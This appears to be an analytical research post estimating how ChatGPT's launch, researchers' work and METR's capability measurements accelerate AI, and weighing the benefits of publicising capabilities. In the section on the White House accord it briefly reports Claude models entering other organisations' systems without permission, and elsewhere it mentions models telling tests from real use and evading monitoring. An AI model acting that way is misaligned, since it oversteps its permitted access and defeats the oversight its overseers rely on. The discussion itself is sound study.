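Habryka's total was a reasonable guess. Figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $360 billion in 2021, $253 billion in 2024 and $581.7 billion in 2025. The first two are within his range for 2023. The figures aren't quite comparable with his total, because they cover money put into companies, including takeovers, but not what Google spends on its own data centres. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investment made up 60% of the 2025 total. Corporate investment rose about 130% that year, which suggests that Habryka's 50% for a typical yearly change was, if anything, too low.

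One commenter thought the figure for large companies was too high. If four companies invested $50 billion each and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all four together and doubted that they could spend more so quickly. They could spend more because they bought far more equipment per employee than this calculation assumes. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That puts their 2024 total at about $250 billion, though some of it paid for things like warehouses.

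The size of total investment does not matter much. Even if it was only $150 billion in 2023, as the commenter claimed, another $10 billion would raise it by 7%, and the gain would be 12 days instead of 4 to 9.

Where the money went matters much more. Large companies' data centres also run shops, advertising and other firms' software, and Epoch AI estimates that even the five AI developers with the most resources had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. Frontier research was also much smaller than the AI business as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. If all frontier developers together spent $10 billion a year on research around the time of ChatGPT's launch (an assumption), then $1 billion of Habryka's $10 billion would have raised their budget by 10%. One year at that level would have gained about 18 days. To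 gain 8 to 16 weeks in a year, they would have needed an extra $3.3 billion to $7.1 billion.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was large enough to supply that much by itself, but the two companies were already discussing a further investment before ChatGPT came out. A few weeks seems the most defensible estimate of the launch's effect. Habryka's range could be right, but only if a large part of the money went straight to frontier research or the race was much worse than it would otherwise have been.

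### What one researcher adds

The same formula gives a rough estimate for direct work, using the number of researchers instead of dollars. If 10,000 researchers work on AI, adding one increases the workforce by 0.01%. With *a* = 0.5, a year of that person's work advances AI by 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 years, or about 26 minutes.

The 10,000 is a round number chosen for the example. Data from Movva and colleagues imply that about 5,500 people were first authors of papers on language models in roughly the first eight months of 2023. If these were the whole field, one more researcher would gain about 47 minutes a year. The count leaves out company staff who publish nothing and includes many people who were only trying out ChatGPT on problems in other subjects. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the true figure for an average researcher could be several times larger or smaller.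 Replaceability also reduces the gain, because somebody who takes a job at a laboratory and is 10% better than the person who would otherwise have got it adds only a tenth as much, or two and a half minutes in the first example.

One published estimate of direct work covers a small project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how the research organisation METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of skilled work for every 1% gain in speed, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or less than three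 years of one person's full-time work.

This rate gives an absurd result when applied to frontier AI. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the training methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much computing power. If the field improves that much every year, a 1% gain is worth about three days. One researcher who found such a gain every 16 hours would move the field forward by more than a year in a single year, which can't be true of thousands of people at once. Trying an idea on NanoGPT takes two minutes, whereas a frontier developer has to test whether an idea still works at a much larger scale, and rivals are often looking for the same improvement. The METR figure shows how little effort progress can take on a small problem that anybody can work on, but it can't replace the 26-minute figure.

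### Launches, researchers and ordinary papers

If an average researcher accelerates AI by 26 minutes per year of work, one week of acceleration equals about 380 researcher-years. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT therefore equals 380 to 1,500 researcher-years, and Habryka's equals 3,000 to 6,000. If 100 people had prepared the launch, each person's share of even the lowest estimate would be 1.7 hours, about four times what the same person would contribute in a year of ordinary research.

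But ChatGPT is a very unusual demonstration. Suppose that 10,000 researchers each publish one paper in a year, and that together the papers bring powerful AI eight weeks closer by attracting imitators, students and investors. The average paper then brings it eight minutes closer. If ten of the papers cause 90% of the effect, each of those ten brings it five days closer, and each of the other 9,990 brings it about 48 seconds closer. A researcher who wrote an ordinary paper would then speed up AI over 30 times as much through a year's research as through the attention that the paper attracts.

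If a frontier developer that does a quarter of the field's research stops for a year, the remaining three quarters make progress at √0.75, or 87%, of the field's old speed, so the field loses about seven weeks of progress.

| Action | Time gained | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Launching ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| Launching ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| One year of research by a developer with a quarter of the field's resources | 7 weeks | formula, with *a* = 0.5 |
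| Publishing one of the ten most influential papers of a year | 5 days | invented example |
| One year's work by one of 10,000 researchers | 26 minutes | formula, with *a* = 0.5 |
| Publishing an ordinary paper | 48 seconds | invented example |

By Christiano's figures, one year of a large developer's research speeds up AI more than the launch of ChatGPT did, while Habryka's figures make the launch equivalent to one or two years of that research. Cottier's estimate of six months for GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind would mean that powerful AI arrives between two and a half weeks and three months sooner, depending on pass-through. That is comparable to a year or so of one large developer's work. Most launches move far less money than ChatGPT did, so direct work is usually the larger effect for a frontier developer. The indirect effect can be larger for a small group that does little frontier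 research but produces a famous demonstration.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This delay to direct work is longer than Christiano's whole estimate for ChatGPT, but the two aren't directly comparable. Other developers can keep working during Anthropic's pause, and Anthropic can do other research, so the field should lose much less than six weeks.

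Comparisons of this kind are easily biased because a few cases dominate. Habryka argued that someone who picks the single biggest product will probably underestimate its effect, since such effects are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the largest are many times the average. This is a fair reason not to assume that ChatGPT's effect was only somewhat bigger than the next product's.

Hindsight can make the indirect effect of a launch look larger than anyone should have expected beforehand. Nobody deciding on a launch knows whether it will be the next ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success surprised even its makers. If one launch in a hundred speeds up AI by four weeks and the rest have no effect, the expected acceleration from a launch is under seven hours. Estimates also contain errors, and the launch with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. If someone studies ChatGPT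 because its effect looks enormous, the true effect is therefore probably a little smaller than it looks.

Comparing the most famous launch with an average researcher is also unfair, because research contributions are heavy-tailed too. A researcher who achieves a hundred times the average gains 44 hours a year in the example above, and a few people, such as those who designed the Transformer, have surely done much more. Their papers also became famous demonstrations. People who want to avoid speeding up AI can't treat the two effects as separate choices, because a stronger model gains time directly and is also more likely to impress people.

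### How much extra money buys

All these estimates assume *a* = 0.5, but nobody has measured it. If most progress comes from larger computers, investors can buy more progress, though only as fast as data centres can be built. If most comes from better methods, money helps only to the extent that it pays for the people and experiments that produce them.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published new evidence on this question in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI had just released a chart of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures and discussed whether companies could use such a measure to limit their pace. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the growth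 in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is roughly 300 times what GPT-3 took, but less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

The figures for individual models support him. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's models show the same thing even more clearly:

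| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI tried to improve its models by making the first stage of training much larger, but the result, GPT-4.5, was weaker than o1 and o3, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In this case, a new method achieved more than a much larger base model, though the reinforcement learning behind o3 also took a lot of computing power.

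Nesov noted that a claim about "most" of the 2026 models allows the strongest to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The limit also applies to a single training run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. If OpenAI had received 10% more money for computing that year, it could have spent nearly all of the increase on looking for better methods. Small training runs are therefore not evidence that extra funding has little effect.

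The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation. If that is right, some of the money that came into AI after ChatGPT may have taken three years to show its full effect, and a study in 2024 would have missed it. Others give more credit to methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that a large part of the recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more computing power. A METR employee, in a personal remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls more efficient use of computing power "one very large component" of the speed-up in AI research.

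In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models still need enormous numbers of examples to learn anything, and have improved mainly because companies buy or generate more and better ones. Each skill requires hundreds of experts to write worked examples, and the industry that supplies such data earns billions of dollars a year. He cites the short lag of open models as evidence, because rivals can collect data from a public model but can't see its training tricks. His disagreement with Kaplan may be smaller than it looks, since better data also let a company reach the same ability with fewer operations and so could count as more efficient training. For indirect acceleration, though, Patel's account implies a higher *a*, because investors can buy expert data more easily than a brilliant idea.

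ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that provides a separate check on the size of the effect. IFP found that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past, it expects this advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. At that rate, 2% to 5% more computing power is worth three to seven days, which agrees well with Christiano's "less than a week".

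The two calculations treat time differently. In the money formula, the gain from a 3.5% rise in investment grows for as long as the rise lasts, from six days after one year to 64 after ten. On IFP's scale, a 3.5% rise in computing power keeps a company about five days ahead, however long the rise lasts. A constant lead makes sense if the extra power only lets the company train each larger model slightly earlier. If it also helps the company discover methods that others build on, the gains can accumulate, as in the money formula. Some accumulation is likely, since so much of the spending goes on experiments.

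The field's overall speed gives only a rough estimate of *a*. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it measured as in the two years before, while growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40%. If spending tripled between those periods (an assumption) and nothing else changed, *a* would be about 0.6 by the first measure and 0.3 by the second. But the speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were only partly due to investment, so both values are probably too high. An *a* of 0.5 therefore seems to overstate indirect acceleration somewhat, at least over a few years.

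If Kaplan is right that a company can reach the frontier with fairly small training runs, imitation could matter more even as money matters less. A rival that learns of a new capability would need less equipment to reproduce it, but would still need the methods and the computing power for all the experiments.

### Whether later launches matter less

A fixed sum of investment now has a much smaller effect. By October 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects that year. Another $10 billion would be a rise of 1.4%, which with *a* = 0.5 would bring AI progress forward by two and a half days. To match the 2% to 5% in Christiano's calculation, a launch would have to attract $15 billion to $37 billion, even if only those four companies' spending is counted.

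But investors now deal in much larger sums. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about a sixth of what the four companies expected to spend in the whole year. If a demonstration persuaded investors to provide even a quarter of that sum in extra funding, the percentage rise would be as large as the one Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. So the growth of investment doesn't by itself show that famous demonstrations matter less.

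There are better reasons to think that they do. After four years of chatbots, coding agents and mathematical proofs, it is hard for one product to change the public's opinion of language models as much as ChatGPT did. Construction is also often a tighter limit than enthusiasm, and in those cases more excitement can't do much until new data centres are ready. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an earlier example from 2025, when OpenAI had around 500,000 advanced chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 of them for months. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its capacity tenfold every year, which You considers unrealistic.

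The boom now depends more on investors' confidence. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered all its spending with operating cash. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and just 16% wanted companies in general to raise it. A demonstration that convinced these managers that customers will keep paying could prevent a cut of tens of billions of dollars, which would have as much effect as causing an equal rise.

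Customers are less doubtful. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. A single announcement has less effect, in either direction, on spending that is based on customers' experience of using AI. An impressive result in 2026 would probably bring powerful AI forward by days at most, unless it came when investors were close to losing confidence.

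## Whether publicity brings benefits that offset the harm

The estimates in the previous section cover only the harm from publicity. But the news that attracts an investor can also lead a government to prepare or a laboratory to improve its security. Someone who thinks faster progress is harmful could still welcome a demonstration that brings powerful AI forward by three days, if it also leaves people much better prepared.

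Christiano made this case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. He had helped start the team and was urging it to publish more, so he was partly defending his own project.

### The case for telling people what models can do

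Christiano wanted the team to share its test tasks, its results and detailed descriptions of what language-model agents do well and badly. He even wanted it to share small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that sharing these things might increase investment in AI, but thought it would still reduce the danger.

A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from thieves, because the damage from a theft depends on what the model can do. Governments also react largely to evidence of dangerous abilities, at least until there is a serious accident. Even a careful company can fail if it makes a wrong assumption, for example that its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". His "wild guess" was that the benefits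 of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. At that ratio, if better understanding reduced the risk by 20%, the acceleration would raise it by 2% to 4%.

Christiano thought the harm was small, partly because of the overhang argument that early spending slows later progress. He also thought the people most eager to speed up AI were already short of chips and trained staff, so convincing others would add little. Because this group already knew the models well, published tests would mostly inform people outside the field. Christiano was thinking of policy, but most investors are outside the field too, so the tests could also inform them.

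He also considered language-model agents an unusually safe kind of AI. Agents in 2023 broke tasks into steps that people could read and judge, and good design let them achieve more with a weaker underlying model. Habryka objected in the comments that companies would soon train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, making the agents harder to check. Christiano guessed that such training would make only a marginal difference to performance. Habryka has turned out to be closer to the truth. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models. The gap between GPT-4o and o1, which had the same pretraining loss, suggests that the gain was substantial. Despite his objection, Habryka thought that sharing information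 about capabilities was good on balance. Another commenter pointed out that the case for better understanding doesn't depend on whether agents are safe.

Other readers worried about the tests themselves. One would judge each test by whether people were going to try the same thing anyway. In 2023, for example, somebody gave an agent destructive instructions and called it ChaosGPT. If that was bound to happen, it would have been better for a careful team to try it first under controlled conditions. But building a more capable version that nobody else would have built could do harm. A second reader asked what the team would do if one of its analyses happened to reveal a large improvement.

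A third feared that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A team member replied that the team had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR later dropped this precaution and now publishes a score for each model. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo" each other's scores.

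Secrecy also has drawbacks, and one commenter gave an example. Some safety researchers had expected agents like AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself, but many of their colleagues were surprised. The commenter suspected that rules against discussing such ideas had kept safety researchers from learning about them, while the people building the systems talked freely.

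### The unilateralist's curse

Even if Christiano was right, letting each person decide alone creates a problem. Suppose 47 people could each publish a harmful result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁷, or 91%, although nearly all of them can see the harm.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the **unilateralist's curse**. When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides. Publication is a particularly clear case, since nobody can make others forget a result. The proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is roughly that each person should do what the group would choose. In the example above, a majority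 vote would almost never go wrong, but it wouldn't help if all 47 people shared the same misconception.

The principle has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. People who were right when most of their colleagues were wrong often had to act alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse isn't a general flaw of collective action, because people who know about it can allow for it. Someone about to publish can ask why nobody else has. If others probably looked at the same result and judged it harmful, that is evidence against publishing, so the case in favour needs to be stronger.

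### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra ran a survey to avoid this trap. She was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought two benefits outweighed that harm: people would realise how close powerful AI was, if it was close, and companies could adopt precautions that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

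Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and sent them a page on the risks and benefits and four pages on the projects she might fund. Thirty people replied. Asked whether the funding would do more good than harm, ignoring what else the money could buy, they answered:

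| Overall view | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were much less settled. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn or found it complicated, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eight people let Cotra publish their answers under their names. Four of these had felt torn, and three of the four ended up leaning positive. One was Habryka, whose answer depended on what the money paid for. He would have opposed a $5 million project to train frontier models on many different games, but expected smaller projects under $1 million to be worthwhile.

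The fourth was Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and answered "No idea". He thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real dangers and make people feel safer than they were. Even if the tests worked, he saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous results. Companies might adjust their models until the tests stopped giving a warning, or carry on despite it. He would have preferred to work on firm limits on AI capabilities straight away, though he agreed that some knowledge of what models can do was probably necessary. His objection challenges the central point of Christiano's argument, because information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

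A commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had much influence over funding in this small field, chose the 47 people herself and began her message with "I want to launch". The answers weren't anonymous, so people who might later need a grant were giving a funder their opinion of her plan. Cotra was also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and she barred ARC Evals from applying.

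The low response rate is a smaller problem than the choice of people. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. But the list may have left out critics, and respondents may have softened their answers. Cotra invited respondents to name people or schools of thought she had overlooked, and nobody did. The survey makes it unlikely that she was alone in her optimism, but it is much weaker evidence that her colleagues were right, because they worked in the same field, read much of the same material and could easily share the same mistakes.

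### What people have done with METR's measurements

METR's best-known result allows a partial check on Christiano's prediction. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR paid experienced developers to do a set of programming and AI research tasks, timed them and gave the same tasks to AI agents. In its first results, published in March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. It later began to double every three to four months.

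The results reached policymakers, as METR intended. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The report's October 2025 update told governments that the best systems' time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Evaluators' work also matters to regulators investigating accidents. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on AI policy, reports that the Federal Trade Commission plans to compel testimony from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic about a series of incidents involving AI agents.

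Investors also noticed METR's work. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia told founders that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents that work on long tasks. Its essay *2026* extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling to predict that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. According to the New York Times article, it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart was holding up the global stock market.

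*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum essay by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, concludes that the chart has probably increased the danger. It argues that investors and AI companies can act on the chart at once, while ordinary people gain little from it because they can try the models themselves. The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies invested enough to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. AI companies may now be treating METR's trend in the same way. The author admits that governments may be using the information well, and is unsure of the overall verdict.

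One reader replied that METR published its first chart in March 2025, so the chart can't have affected the models already on it, and that scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will. The first point is correct, but it doesn't rule out an effect on later models. In the second, the reader overlooks that companies choose how much computing power to buy.

It's still doubtful that the chart led to much investment. Sequoia's essay relies at least as much on Claude Code and other agents that its readers could already use, and by 2026 investors could also look at AI companies' sales. By the figures in the previous section, an extra $10 billion in 2026 would bring AI progress forward by two and a half days. The chart would therefore do more harm than good only if it attracted a great deal of new investment or helped governments very little. Soares's doubt is about how much it helps governments.

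Measurements can also mislead the people they are meant to prepare. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this score did much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to test it on. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of human testers too small and unrepresentative to support the conclusions people draw. METR was open about much of this, but charts circulate on social media without their margins of error.

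Careful testing can also dampen excitement. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, developers believed that AI tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. Sceptics cited the trial widely, although METR later estimated that the tools had come to save about 20% of developers' time. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Christiano had wanted to publicise AI's limits as well as its abilities, and results like these might make investors more cautious.

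The conflict between informing the public and helping rivals came up again in November 2026, when METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

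These redactions can limit diffusion, but every competitor still knows that AI can apparently double a laboratory's pace. The news probably encouraged rivals only slightly, since OpenAI was already trying to build an automated researcher. It surprised some well-informed outsiders more. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy is close to what she had hoped for in 2023, a precaution that depends on a measured ability, though Anthropic decides how to apply it.

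### Public opinion, laws and company policy

Four years of famous AI products have not persuaded most Americans to support faster AI development. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same overall figure, 63%, for February.

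However, this majority already existed in August 2023, when 72% of voters in a poll described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The figures in 2026 were lower, but the questions differed, so people haven't necessarily become less worried. Still, there is no sign that later demonstrations increased the majority. People also continue to be surprised by AI's progress. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

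Public support for slowing AI also has limits. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A politician could cite the poll to support either slowing AI down or trying to outpace China.

AI became an important election issue. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On the same day, voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and permits.

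Fear of powerful AI explains only part of this. In a survey of 1,000 adults that August, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. So people were objecting mostly to the data centres themselves. But demonstrations of AI help to attract investment in data centres, so the opposition works against this form of acceleration, whatever its motives.

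The backlash could noticeably slow AI progress. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If the backlash cut the field's resources by a tenth for one year, it would delay progress by about 19 days with *a* = 0.5, which would outweigh the acceleration from several impressive announcements. The delay would be shorter if companies built abroad, and Google has already announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

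National law has changed less. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, checks by a separate team, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The companies had publicly asked for stricter rules only weeks before. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that they already had most of these controls.

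Accidents probably did more than measurements to bring about the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects it with recent incidents, including four in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Christiano had expected information about capabilities to matter most for policy if there were no such accidents. Once they happened, officials had less need for measurements as evidence that agents could be dangerous, but they still needed evaluators to find out what had gone wrong.

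Companies' own plans for a slowdown use measurement more directly. In September 2026 Amodei called on all frontier developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed using pretraining loss as a common speed limit. Kaplan replied that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that companies could get round it with more reinforcement learning, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He would combine measures including scores on capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

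If companies adopt such limits, the limits will depend on the kind of testing that Cotra wanted to fund, and preventing one jump in capabilities could offset the acceleration many times over. So far the limits are only proposals. In 2026 there is a partial answer to Soares's question about what anyone would do with a bad result, but hardly any of it is binding.

### Warnings as advertising

Warnings about AI can attract founders and investors as well as new researchers, since a machine able to overpower humanity may also sound like a business opportunity. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum essay, argues that AI progress and predictions of doom reinforce each other. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. Yudkowsky, in turn, had an article in *Time* and gave a TED talk only after AI had become impressive.

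The early history of DeepMind offers some support. One commenter recalls that co-founder Shane Legg won a prize from the institute Yudkowsky helped found, and that he and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through its 2010 conference. Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer. But Legg was already interested in building general AI, so the community worried about AI may have contributed an introduction to a rich investor more than the idea. The founders might have found money elsewhere, perhaps a year or two later.

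Several readers replied that the effect must be far smaller now that everybody can see how much money AI earns, since investors can learn that AI is important from OpenAI's accounts rather than from Yudkowsky. Another reader asked what people who believe in the danger are supposed to do instead, since nobody can organise a response to a risk that nobody mentions. They could try to discourage investors by calling AI empty hype, but this would be false and few people would believe it. The advertising effect is therefore a reason to choose an audience carefully and to explain the danger without dwelling on the power and wealth that AI might bring, but not a good reason to keep quiet.

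Warnings from AI companies deserve more suspicion, because the companies have something to sell. METR examined Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that its models were improving twice as fast as before could appeal to investors as well as alarm them. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects a different motive. He has called the companies' safety campaign a "moat", meaning that strict rules would burden smaller competitors that can't afford to comply.

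Neither motive shows that a warning is false, and a company can believe in a danger that it also profits from describing. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. The White House accord required its signatories to give up very little. Anthropic's decision to put off its next large training run by at least six weeks is a bigger sacrifice, especially if its rivals keep going.
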